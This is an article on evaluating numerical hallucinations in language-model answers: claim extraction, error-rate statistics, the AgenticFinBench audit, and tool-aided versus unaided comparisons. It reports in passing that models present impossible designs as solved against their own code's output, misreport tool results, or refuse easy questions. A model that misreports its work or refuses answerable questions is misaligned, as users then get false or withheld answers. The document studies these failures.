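Researchers often use a language model to split an answer into claims. In *AgenticFinBench*, released in November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reads the question and the answer and lists every statement that outside evidence could confirm or refute. Each claim may contain only one value, event, source or mechanism. A numerical claim must name the entity, the quantity and the value, and keep any unit, currency and period that the answer gives. For example, "+16.6% YTD" in an answer about the toy company Pop Mart becomes a claim that its stock was up 16.6% for the year as of 21 September 2026. The model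 leaves out forecasts, opinions and recommendations.

How an answer is split into claims affects its error rate. If the model had given the payment as 1,250 dollars and multiplied it by 360, the total of 450,000 dollars and the interest of 250,000 dollars would also be wrong. That one mistake would count as three false claims, or as one if the splitter kept the sentence whole. Claim-level error rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both split answers in much the same way.

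### Claim-level and response-level rates

If an answer has n claims and each has an independent probability p of being wrong, then

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5% of answers with 50 claims contain at least one error. The share is 9.6% for answers with 10 claims and 86.6% for answers with 200.

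Errors often come in groups, as the three false loan amounts do, and this lowers the response-level rate. Suppose 100 answers contain 50 claims each, and 50 of the 5,000 claims are false. If the false claims come in groups of five, only 10 answers contain an error. With the same claim-level rate of 1%, the response-level rate could be anywhere from 1%, if all 50 false claims are in one answer, to 50%, if each is in a different answer.

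In August 2025, OpenAI published error rates per claim and per response for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing. With GPT-5 in thinking mode, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained a major incorrect claim. For o3, the rates were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5's responses had 7.2 correct claims on average, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The 4.8% is lower partly because it excludes minor errors, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to errors clustering in the same responses.

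The response-level rate matters more to someone who will act on the whole answer. But a model can lower that rate by writing less, and can lower its claim-level rate by adding obvious facts. A study should report both rates, along with the number of claims per answer.

### The two-stage audit in AgenticFinBench

*AgenticFinBench* contains 230 requests from real users, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. Only 14 are mainly for data or a calculation, while 62 are for investment research. The 18 configurations (pairings of a model with a harness) produced 4,140 answers containing 232,698 claims, about 56 per answer.

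These requests have no gold answers, so another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, audits every claim in two stages:

1. **Provenance.** The auditor looks for support in the trace. Tool outputs, retrieved text and calculations with inputs from the trace all count, but the tested model's own reasoning does not.
2. **Verification.** The auditor looks for reliable evidence about whether the claim is true, and searches the web if the trace is not enough. It may refute a claim only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it for the same period.

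The two verdicts give four outcomes.

| Outcome | Support in the trace | Verification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any verdict | Inflation of 3%, copied from inaccurate reading notes |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Confirmed | A correct definition of the cost of capital |
| Unverified | No | Undecided | A property yield of 5% to 5.5% |
| Hallucinated | No | Refuted | Pop Mart's stock up 16.6% for the year |

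The Pop Mart claim came from Kimi K3. It had retrieved a report that the stock was down 18% for the year at 153.70 Hong Kong dollars, and a later closing price of 155.10. Together these imply a fall of about 17%, so Kimi's figure was nearly the right size but had the wrong sign.

### Hallucination rates for 18 configurations

Hallucination rates ranged from 0.03% to 2.38% of claims, but from 0.9% to 47.0% of answers. The table shows nine of the 18 configurations.

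| Model and harness | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims (%) | Answers with a hallucination (%) | Unverified claims (%) | Verified but ungrounded claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32.1 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.36 | 14.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 46.2 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 2.41 | 17.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini CLI | 85.1 | 0.23 | 12.6 | 6.44 | 13.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code CLI | 56.0 | 0.40 | 16.5 | 3.29 | 26.11 |
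| Kimi K3, Kimi hosted | 72.9 | 0.45 | 22.2 | 3.80 | 13.65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, WorkBuddy | 41.6 | 0.92 | 27.4 | 1.77 | 4.11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 0.62 | 41.7 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 38.7 | 2.38 | 41.7 | 23.37 | 62.03 |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49.0 | 2.13 | 47.0 | 26.00 | 70.91 |

DeepSeek in the Pi harness and DuMate have the same response-level rate, although DuMate's claim-level rate is almost four times as high. DeepSeek's answers in Pi are more than three times as long as DuMate's, which gives each one more chances to contain an error. The two rates can also rank systems in opposite orders, since DeepSeek has a higher claim-level rate in WorkBuddy than in Pi but a lower response-level rate.

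Length has a similar effect within one configuration. When the researchers sorted Kimi K3's answers into four groups by number of claims, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated or unverified claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. The share of claims that were hallucinated or unverified stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% in all four groups.

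If errors were independent and every answer had the average length, about 54% of DeepSeek's answers in Pi would contain a hallucination, but only 41.7% do. The difference comes partly from errors that occur together and partly from the unequal lengths of the answers.

The highest rates, those of DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro, are the least certain because the traces for these systems are incomplete. If either system copied a false claim from a source, the claim could look ungrounded and be counted as a hallucination. Without these two systems, the rates range from 0.03% to 0.92% of claims and from 0.9% to 41.7% of answers.

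The rates also leave out false claims that the trace supports. For Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code CLI, the auditor refuted 40 such claims, and counting them would raise the rate from 0.40% to about 0.71%.

All these rates combine figures with other kinds of claims. The extracting model labels each claim as a numerical fact, a derived number, an event, a source attribution or a mechanism, but the published rates pool all five. DuMate's refuted claims, for instance, include one that attributes a fund's fee to active stock picking, although the fund passively tracks an index. OpenAI's rates also cover claims of every kind. The Pop Mart figure shows that numerical hallucinations occur, but not how common they are among numbers.

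### True claims missing from the trace

GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in only 0.9% of its answers, yet 14.78% of its claims were true but absent from the trace. For DeepSeek in Pi, the figures were 41.7% and 1.48%. A checker that flagged every ungrounded claim would have ranked GPT-6 Astra well below DeepSeek.

Depending on the configuration, 42.72% to 91.45% of its flags would have been false alarms. The actual share may be higher, because some of the unverified claims are probably also true.

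How often a model makes true but ungrounded claims depends heavily on the harness. *AgenticFinBench* ran three models in the same three harnesses, with these percentages of verified but ungrounded claims:

| Model | Codex CLI | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.20 | 15.45 | 34.97 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.33 | 1.48 | 17.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.28 | 12.18 | 46.91 |

To compare the influence of the harness and the model, the researchers computed this share for each question and removed differences between questions. The harness accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation and the model for 8.8%. For overall answer quality, the harness accounted for 2.4% and the model for 3.7%.

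"Harness" here includes the software, instructions and tools. In Pi, DeepSeek had instructions to search when needed and cite its sources, while DSH passed it the question with only default instructions. The different instructions alone could explain much of the difference between 1.48% and 17.25%.

Some of the variation may also come from how each harness records its work. For Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex CLI, 56.5% of answers have no recorded tool call, but only 8.3% have no grounded claim. Either the tool-call count misses some retrieval, or the auditor accepted evidence from elsewhere in the trace.

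Simple questions produced more true but ungrounded claims and fewer hallucinations than complex ones. Averaged over the configurations, 36.1% of claims on direct retrieval questions were verified but ungrounded, and 12.2% of answers contained a hallucination. On the most complex questions, the figures were 13.3% and 19.6%. Models may answer easy questions from memory more often, and their memory is usually right on such questions.

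### Unverified claims and mistakes by the auditor

The published hallucination rates do not count unverified claims as false. Counting all of them as false raises GPT-6 Astra's rate from 0.03% of claims to an upper limit of 1.38%. At least one hallucinated or unverified claim appears in 13.5% of its answers.

The treatment of unverified claims can change a ranking. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is a quarter of the rate for DeepSeek in WorkBuddy (0.23% against 0.92%), but its upper limit is much higher (6.67% against 2.69%). One way to estimate a rate between these limits is to assume that unverified claims are false as often as the ungrounded claims that the auditor could settle. This gives 0.34% for Gemini and 1.24% for DeepSeek, so Gemini's rate is again lower. The assumption may be too generous to the models, since an invented detail can be hard to refute.

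The number of unverified claims also depends on how long the auditor searches. Some audits had a time limit, and the auditor was instructed to leave a claim undecided if it ran out of evidence. A claim labelled hallucinated was also changed to unverified if a later check found that the evidence did not contradict it.

Financial experts tested the auditor on a random sample. It matched their final labels on 92.33% of 2,126 provenance verdicts (kappa 0.81) and 91.62% of 1,372 verification verdicts (kappa 0.82). The experts agreed with each other about as often (93.13% and 90.31%).

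The agreement is good, but a disagreement rate of about 8% is large compared with hallucination rates below 1%. False refutations cannot be common for GPT-6 Astra, because the auditor refuted only two of its 7,380 claims. Missed errors are harder to rule out. If 1% of the claims labelled verified but ungrounded were false, GPT-6 Astra's rate would rise by 0.15 percentage points, about five times the published 0.03%. The experts also did not check how answers were split into claims, so none of these figures would include a false number that the extracting model skipped.

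### Intervals for rare errors

GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in 2 of its 230 answers, or 0.87%. The most common formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.3% to 2.1%, although a rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For 2 errors in 230 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 3.1%. For no errors in 20 answers, it runs from 0% to 16%, while the common formula gives an interval of zero width.

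Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated data where they knew the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the common formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%.

### Intervals for errors that occur together

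The Wilson formula assumes independent observations. That is reasonable for answers to 230 different requests, but not for thousands of claims from those answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related observations, such as the claims in one answer:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The score s is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, s̄ is the average score, and n is the number of claims. The sum covers every ordered pair of different claims from the same answer. It is large when false claims tend to occur in the same answers.

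In the example with 50 false claims among 5,000, the ordinary standard error is 0.14 percentage points. If the false claims come in groups of five, the clustered standard error is 0.30 points. The 95% interval then widens from 0.7%–1.3% to 0.4%–1.6%.

Resampling by cluster, also known as a cluster bootstrap, does the same job without a formula for the standard error. For 230 answers, it works like this:

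1. Draw 230 answers at random from the original 230, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims of each drawn answer together.
3. Divide the number of false claims in the drawn answers by their total number of claims.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*AgenticFinBench* computes its intervals by resampling questions. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, the interval for verified but ungrounded claims is 10.83% to 23.73%. Treating its 10,626 claims as independent would give about 16.5% to 17.9%, an interval one ninth as wide. For estimating this percentage, the claims contain about as much information as 130 independent ones, probably because the model retrieved evidence for some answers and wrote others largely from memory.

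No standard correction factor would work for every test. Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading test and by 3.05 on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, resampling by cluster widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which has models play strategy games, the intervals widened by a median factor of 4.1.

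Questions can form clusters too. A researcher might make 200 loan questions by putting different amounts into 10 templates. A model that misreads the interest rate in one template could fail all 20 questions made from it. The researcher should resample whole templates, with all their questions and claims, because errors within a template are related. For the same reason, Miller treats 2,500 mathematics questions as 250 clusters, each containing one problem in several languages.

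But ten templates are too few for resampling to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both the clustered standard error and ordinary resampling gave intervals that were too narrow for small clustered samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate, performed well at every sample size. Resampling is also unreliable when errors are very rare. GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in two answers, but about 13% of random draws miss both, so resampling gives a lower limit of 0.0% for its response-level rate.

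Sometimes only the overall rate is available, so researchers can't resample the individual results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had only the overall rate for 670 generated answers to 52 prompts. It used a Wilson interval with n = 52 instead of 670, which is cautious because it counts all the answers to a prompt as a single observation.

When two models answer the same questions, researchers should compute an interval for the difference between them, using the same random draws for both. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, does this with 489 clusters. If both models find the same questions hard, the shared difficulty partly cancels out, which usually narrows the interval.

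Even with this method, 230 questions are enough to distinguish only a few of the configurations in *AgenticFinBench*. When the researchers ranked all 18 by response-level rate and compared each with the next, the interval for the difference excluded zero in only 2 of 17 comparisons. DeepSeek's claim-level rate was clearly higher in WorkBuddy than in DSH (0.92% against 0.61%). Its response-level rate was lower in WorkBuddy (27.4% against 31.3%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

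## Comparing tool-aided with unaided answers

A model can answer every question twice, once with a tool and once without it. Comparing the two answers to each question can show whether the tool reduces false numbers.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The tool-aided and unaided runs should differ only in whether the model has the tool. Both should use the same model, questions, gold values and tolerance, and the same rule on whether the model may answer "I don't know".

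Tool-aided and unaided answers need to come from the same model, not from a model trained to use tools and the original it came from, because training alone can change how many numbers a model invents. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Mistral-7B summarised 240 financial texts, and 5.4% of its summaries contained an invented currency amount. After extra training on financial writing, 82.5% did. Neither version had a tool. Anyone who gave the retrained version a calculator and compared it with the original would attribute the effect of the training to the calculator.

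The tool-aided and unaided prompts should also give the model the same option to abstain. If only the unaided prompt demands a number, the model has to guess at questions it would otherwise decline, and the absence of those guesses from the tool-aided answers then looks like an effect of the tool.

An unaided model can either answer directly, writing only the number, or first work through the calculation in words, which usually helps with arithmetic. A tool should be compared with the better of these two baselines, since a user without a tool could choose either. More reasoning does not always improve the answer. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemini model used 21.3 times as many tokens on its highest thinking setting as on its lowest and did worse on some tasks.

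A third baseline separates writing code from running it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, had models write a program and then work out its output without an interpreter. On 40 kinds of algorithmic task, this was only 0.15 percentage points more accurate than reasoning in words, while running the code was 31.6 points more accurate. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the interpreter.

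Accuracy, the abstention rate and the rate of confident wrong answers can be measured both with and without the tool. Faithfulness to the tool's output and how often the model ignores that output can be measured only in the run with the tool. In either run, the model can falsely claim to have used a calculator.

### An invented example with 200 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 200 loan questions unaided and then again with a calculator. It gives all its wrong numbers without a warning.

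| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, share of questions | Wrong, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 120 | 60 | 20 | 30.0% | 33.3% (60 of 180) |
| With the calculator | 170 | 18 | 12 | 9.0% | 9.6% (18 of 188) |

An attempt is a question for which the model gave a number. The share of all questions that the model answered with a false number measures how often users receive false numbers, while the share of attempts that were false measures how often the model is wrong when it gives a number.

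A model can lower both rates by declining the questions it would get wrong. If the unaided model had declined 42 of the 60 questions it got wrong, it would also have given false numbers on 9% of questions, but it would not have answered any more questions correctly. In the example, the calculator also raised the number of correct answers from 120 to 170. A study should therefore publish all three counts.

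The trace shows that in 7 of the 18 wrong answers in the calculator run, the model reported something other than what the calculator returned. In the other 11, it accurately reported a wrong output, for example because it had entered 15 years instead of 30. Perfect copying would therefore correct at most 7 answers and leave at least 11 wrong, or 5.5% of questions. The 60 unaided errors cannbe divided this way because there was no calculator output to compare them with, so it would be misleading to say that the calculator raised the number of unfaithful answers from 0 to 7.

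### McNemar's test

The totals of 60 and 18 do not show which questions changed. Suppose that the model got 10 questions wrong in both runs.

| | Wrong with the calculator | Not wrong with the calculator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unaided | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Not wrong unaided | 8 | 132 | 140 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The risk difference is the change in the error rate between the two runs. It depends only on the questions that changed:

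risk difference = (8 − 50) / 200 = −21 percentage points

McNemar's test also uses only those 58 questions. If the calculator made no difference, a question would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 8 in 58 tosses is about 1 in 64 million. When many questions change, a simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

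χ² = (50 − 8)² / (50 + 8) = 30.4

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time, so 30.4 is very strong evidence of a real difference.

The test does not give the size of the effect, so a study should also report an interval for the risk difference. With b = 50, c = 8 and n = 200, an approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives a reduction of 14.1 to 27.9 points. If the 200 questions came from a few templates, both the test and the interval would overstate the evidence, and the researcher should resample whole templates instead.

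The 8 questions the model got wrong only with the calculator are worth reading individually, because the total doesn't show them. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the calculator. A model often answers the same question differently on a second attempt, so two unaided runs would also differ on some questions. Repeating each condition several times shows how much of the change is ordinary variation.

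### Geochemistry with and without a simulator

Zhang and colleagues also gave their 158 multiple-choice questions about PHREEQC simulations to models without a simulator. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the score with the report pasted into the tool output minus the better unaided score.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Simulator, table of contents | Simulator, report pasted in | Gain (points) |
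|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0 | 39.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.9 | 34.2 | 75.3 | 70.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 57.0 | 65.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1 | 36.1 | 57.0 | 67.7 | 26.6 |

No model scored above 46.2% without the simulator. Always choosing the most common answer letter would score 32.9%, the same as GPT-5.2 with written reasoning. Written reasoning raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for the other two, although differences of a few points on 158 questions could be due to chance.

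The measured benefit of the simulator depends on the harness. For GPT-5.1, the benefit is 26.6 points when the harness pastes in the report but only 15.8 points when it provides a table of contents. A developer who had tested only with the table of contents would have underestimated the benefit by more than 10 points.

The simulator's arithmetic explains only part of the gap of up to 45 points. The agents could also take up to 24 steps and consult a file that listed the chemical species, minerals and gases in the database, while the unaided models were given only the question. The gold values also came from PHREEQC with the same database, so an unaided model that used slightly different constants could give a reasonable value and still be wrong in the last digit. Such questions are a good test of whether an agent can operate PHREEQC, but they exaggerate how wrong unaided models are about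 the chemistry.

The unaided models also had to choose one of the four options, so the results show how often they were wrong when forced to answer. They may give a false number less often when they are free not to answer.

### Medical calculations

The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes how Goodell and colleagues tested language models on 48 medical calculation tasks. Agents based on GPT got 64% of the answers wrong without tools and 4.8% wrong with calculators built for the specific tasks. For agents based on LLaMA, the error rate fell from 88% to 16%.

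The GPT agents' error rate fell by a factor of 13 and the LLaMA agents' by a factor of 5.5, but the LLaMA agents' rate fell by more percentage points (72, compared with 59.2 for the GPT agents). The drop in percentage points is more useful to a hospital because it gives the number of errors avoided per 100 calculations.

The task-specific calculators also did better than a code interpreter alone. An interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still has to supply the formula, which a task-specific calculator contains. Part of the improvement therefore came from medical knowledge in the tools.

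*MedCalc-Bench*, the medical calculation test discussed earlier, says a model must know the rule or equation, find the patient's values in a long note, and do the arithmetic, which is the only step a code interpreter helps with.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) estimated how much knowing the formula and its rules matters by adding the formula, the definitions of its inputs and any scoring rules to the prompt. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions. GLM-4.7 had a larger rise, from 36.0% to 85.5%, on a sample of 275 questions. If a tool had supplied the same formulas, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of tool use in a simple comparison of tool-aided and unaided answers.

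The baseline in this experiment may have been tool-aided. Both models had access to Python, although the prompt did not tell them to use it, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes used it. That would explain why GLM-4.6V scored 16 points higher than its successor when neither was given the formulas. Evaluators should therefore check the log of each unaided run to confirm that the model made no tool calls.

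Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 points of the test's difficulty to remembering formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to finding the patient's values. The arithmetic figure is the least certain. It comes from comparing the GLM models with GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model that also had search and other tools, so it also includes the difference between the models.

The gold values had faults too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the programs that produced them, including a misspelled variable name that removed the points for liver disease from one risk score. A model that applied the published rule correctly would have been marked wrong.

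Published MedCalc-Bench scores rarely come in pairs that differ only in whether the model used tools. Krohn-Grimberghe lists 50.9% for GPT-4 with written reasoning and 48.5% for GPT-4 with reasoning and code, but only the first prompt included a worked example, so the difference does not show whether code helps. For Claude Opus 4.5, the list includes a company-reported score of 61.3% with extended thinking and Python, but no unaided score.

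*AgentMD* reports that an agent with clinical calculators answered 87.7% of medical risk questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. The agent had built its 2,164 calculators from published medical papers. This is a fair comparison of two products, but it does not measure how much exact arithmetic improves accuracy.

### Financial tables

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the unaided results for a comparison in finance. The researchers took sentences from the 2024 annual reports of 453 large American companies, hid one number in each, and asked models to recover it from the report's tables and nearby text. The models wrote out their reasoning but had no tools. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the 16 models, with the number of questions of each type in brackets.

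| Model | All questions | One table cell (1,606) | One quantity compared across periods or categories (635) | Two quantities (135) | Three or more quantities (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |

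Claude Sonnet 4's four scores by question type imply an overall accuracy of at most 93%, so at least one of its published figures is probably wrong. The last column covers only ten questions, so it is weak evidence about any model.

A calculator could not have corrected most of these errors. About two thirds of the questions required only copying a value from a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right value in 97.8% of its answers but the right unit in 93.1%. Llama-3.3-70B often left out the scale, writing "$150" instead of "$150 million". Adding the missing scale would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

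A calculator could even lower a score on one of the harder questions, which asked how much a fund paid for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million, ignoring the mortgage. A calculator would have confirmed this wrong answer, because 0.9 × 62.1 rounds to 55.9.

Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that an 18.1% share of the mortgage was $7.2 million. It estimated the whole mortgage at $39.7 million, subtracted that from the price and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million. Its answer, $20.2 million, matched the report. Without rounding along the way, the calculation is

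0.9 × (62.1 − 7.2 / 0.181) = 20.1

With a calculator, the same correct reasoning would have given 20.1, which is wrong under the scoring rule. The table's figures are rounded, so they cannot determine the last digit.

The selection of questions may also favour some models. The researchers kept a hidden number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged the context sufficient to find it. They then tested the same three models, so their unaided scores could be higher than on a neutral selection.

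To complete the comparison, a researcher could give the same models a calculator and the same sentences, and report the results for lookups and calculations separately. A calculator should make no difference to lookups, so a gain on them would be a warning sign.

Surveys of consumer chatbots are a poor substitute for an unaided baseline. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a test by Saturn, a company that sells AI software to financial advisers. The chatbots failed 57% of the time, but an answer had to include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline to pass. Omissions accounted for more than half of the failures. Even on easy questions without calculation, average accuracy was 54%. The 57% therefore does not measure how often the chatbots gave false numbers, and the test did not compare answers with and without a tool.

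### Impossible designs with and without Python

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (October 2026) tested stronger models. They described steel beams under load and spinning turbine disks, and asked for several engineering quantities. In half of the questions, the stated load or speed was more than the beam or disk could withstand, so at least one requested quantity did not exist. The model should then withhold that value or report that it cannot solve the problem.

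Claude Opus 5 solved all 38 possible designs without Python, so a tool could not have improved its score on them. But it rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams and 9 of 18 impossible disks, and it reported the other 28 impossible problems as solved.

With Python, Opus 5 again accepted 28 impossible designs. In 22 of these answers, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed, which was evidence for abstaining. Neither Opus 5 nor Claude Fable 5.1 showed a detectable change with Python (McNemar's test, p ≥ 0.38 for both).

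These samples could easily miss a moderate effect. Even if every change is in the same direction, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 5% only if at least six answers change between right and wrong, since 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031. Six is about a third of a sample of 18 or 20 questions.

Changing the models' prompt had a larger effect than giving them Python. Yang and Wang told the models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from 5 and 9 respectively, and neither rejected any of the possible ones. But Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 16 of 20 beam problems that it should have solved. If a researcher used this prompt only in the run with Python, the prompt's effect would look like an effect of Python.

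Yang and Wang ran 40 tests, and some would produce small p-values by chance. Correcting for this raised the p-value for the nine changes for Opus 5 from about 0.004 to 0.14, which is no longer significant. The result for Opus 4.8 remained significant after the correction, with a p-value of 0.0095.

### What distorts the gap

A tool looks less useful than it is when a test includes questions that a model can answer from memory. For example, a model can name the Los Angeles Lakers as the team with which Kobe Bryant started his professional career, with or without a search tool. Zhuang and colleagues excluded such questions, including one about the distance between the Los Angeles and San Francisco airports, from their 2023 test, ToolQA. On the remaining questions, ChatGPT without tools answered about 5% of the easy set and 2% of the hard set correctly, while the best systems with tools reached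 43.15% and 8.2%.

Removing questions that models can answer from memory overstates how much tools help in ordinary use. The unaided scores in ToolQA are low largely because Zhuang and colleagues chose questions that an unaided model could not answer. The gap of about 38 points on the easy set shows how much tools help when a question needs them, but most users also ask questions that don't need tools.

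Testing a tool on questions that a model has already failed also exaggerates the tool's benefit. For the mathematical part of ToolQA, Zhuang and colleagues used school problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, so a second unaided attempt would get a few of the problems right. A run with a tool would improve by chance in the same way, and the improvement would look like an effect of the tool. Selecting the questions with one unaided run and measuring the baseline with another avoids this error.

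*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) describes two useful controls, though it tests code search rather than numerical calculation. The first flags possible memorisation when a model without tools scores more than half of what it scores with a basic text search. The second is a placebo tool that returns random output. The real tools beat the placebo for eight of nine models. For two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B, the placebo lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 4.4 points compared with text search alone. A numerical test could use a calculator that returns irrelevant results as its placebo.

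A tool can improve accuracy only slightly on easy arithmetic. In the interpreter experiment by Yang and colleagues, five of the 14 models solved more than 90% of the problems without a tool. Gemini-3.7-flash scored 94.0%, so even a perfect calculator could add only 6 points. A small gain on such a test would be weak evidence of how much a tool helps with longer calculations, so a study should report the gain separately for easy and hard problems.

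Prompt wording can also change the result. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raised accuracy on questions a program could answer, but also made comparisons with unaided reasoning more sensitive to wording. On questions about molecules, accuracy was higher when the model called the tool more often. A prompt that discourages calls could therefore make a good tool look useless. Testing several wordings and reporting the share of questions on which the model called the tool under each would reveal this problem.

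### When a tool makes answers worse

A tool can lower accuracy even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, first without a tool and then with a related but unnecessary one. For example, a model had to find an indefinite integral when its only tool was for definite integrals. Accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

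| Model | Correct without the tool (%) | Correct with the unneeded tool (%) | Called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |

Across the models, 1,056 answers were correct only without the tool and 16 were correct only with it. Random variation could not produce such an uneven split, even though each model attempted each question only once per condition.

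Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of cases, so unnecessary calls cannot explain its loss of accuracy. In one case, it correctly named an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. A refusal like this lowers accuracy without adding a false number, so counting only confident wrong answers would miss the harm.

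The effect was weaker for questions about units of measurement, such as the number of metres in a kilometre. Median accuracy was still 91% on these questions, compared with 37% on indefinite integrals. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 23.4% to 64.4%, but such an instruction also made models use the tool somewhat less when they needed it.

A faulty tool can also do more harm than good, as the broken calculator of 2024 did for all five models. Whether it does depends on how often the tool fails and how readily the model accepts wrong outputs. Let f be the share of tool outputs that are wrong, A the share of those that the model adopts, and e the model's unaided error rate. Even if the model answers every other question correctly, its accuracy with the tool is at most 1 − f × A. The tool therefore lowers accuracy whenever

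f × A > e

Yang and colleagues measured e and A for models using a Python interpreter. GPT-5.4-nano had an unaided error rate of 6.4% and adopted 60.4% of the wrong outputs, so an interpreter that was wrong more than 10.6% of the time would make it less accurate. Gemini-3.7-flash adopted only 8.3%, so its threshold is 72%. The real thresholds are probably lower because models also make mistakes when the tool works. They could also change if faults were rare, since Yang and colleagues measured adoption in runs where they corrupted every output.

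The risk grows when a calculation depends on another tool's result. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. The models got more than 98% of the tasks right when both tools worked. When both returned wrong values, accuracy fell to between 19.8% and 26.2%, depending on the combination of tools.

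## Whether the written reasoning supports the computed answer

An answer can give the right number, copied correctly from the tool, without justifying it. A check that only compares numbers would accept such an answer. In mathematics, however, readers often want the explanation, and a model with a code interpreter can find a correct answer without showing why it is correct.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) defines tool-induced myopia, which it classes as a hallucination, as cases where the code is appropriate and runs without error, but the model uses its output in place of reasoning that the problem requires. Using code for an exact calculation does not count, as long as the solution also gives the necessary derivation.

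### A minimum found by search

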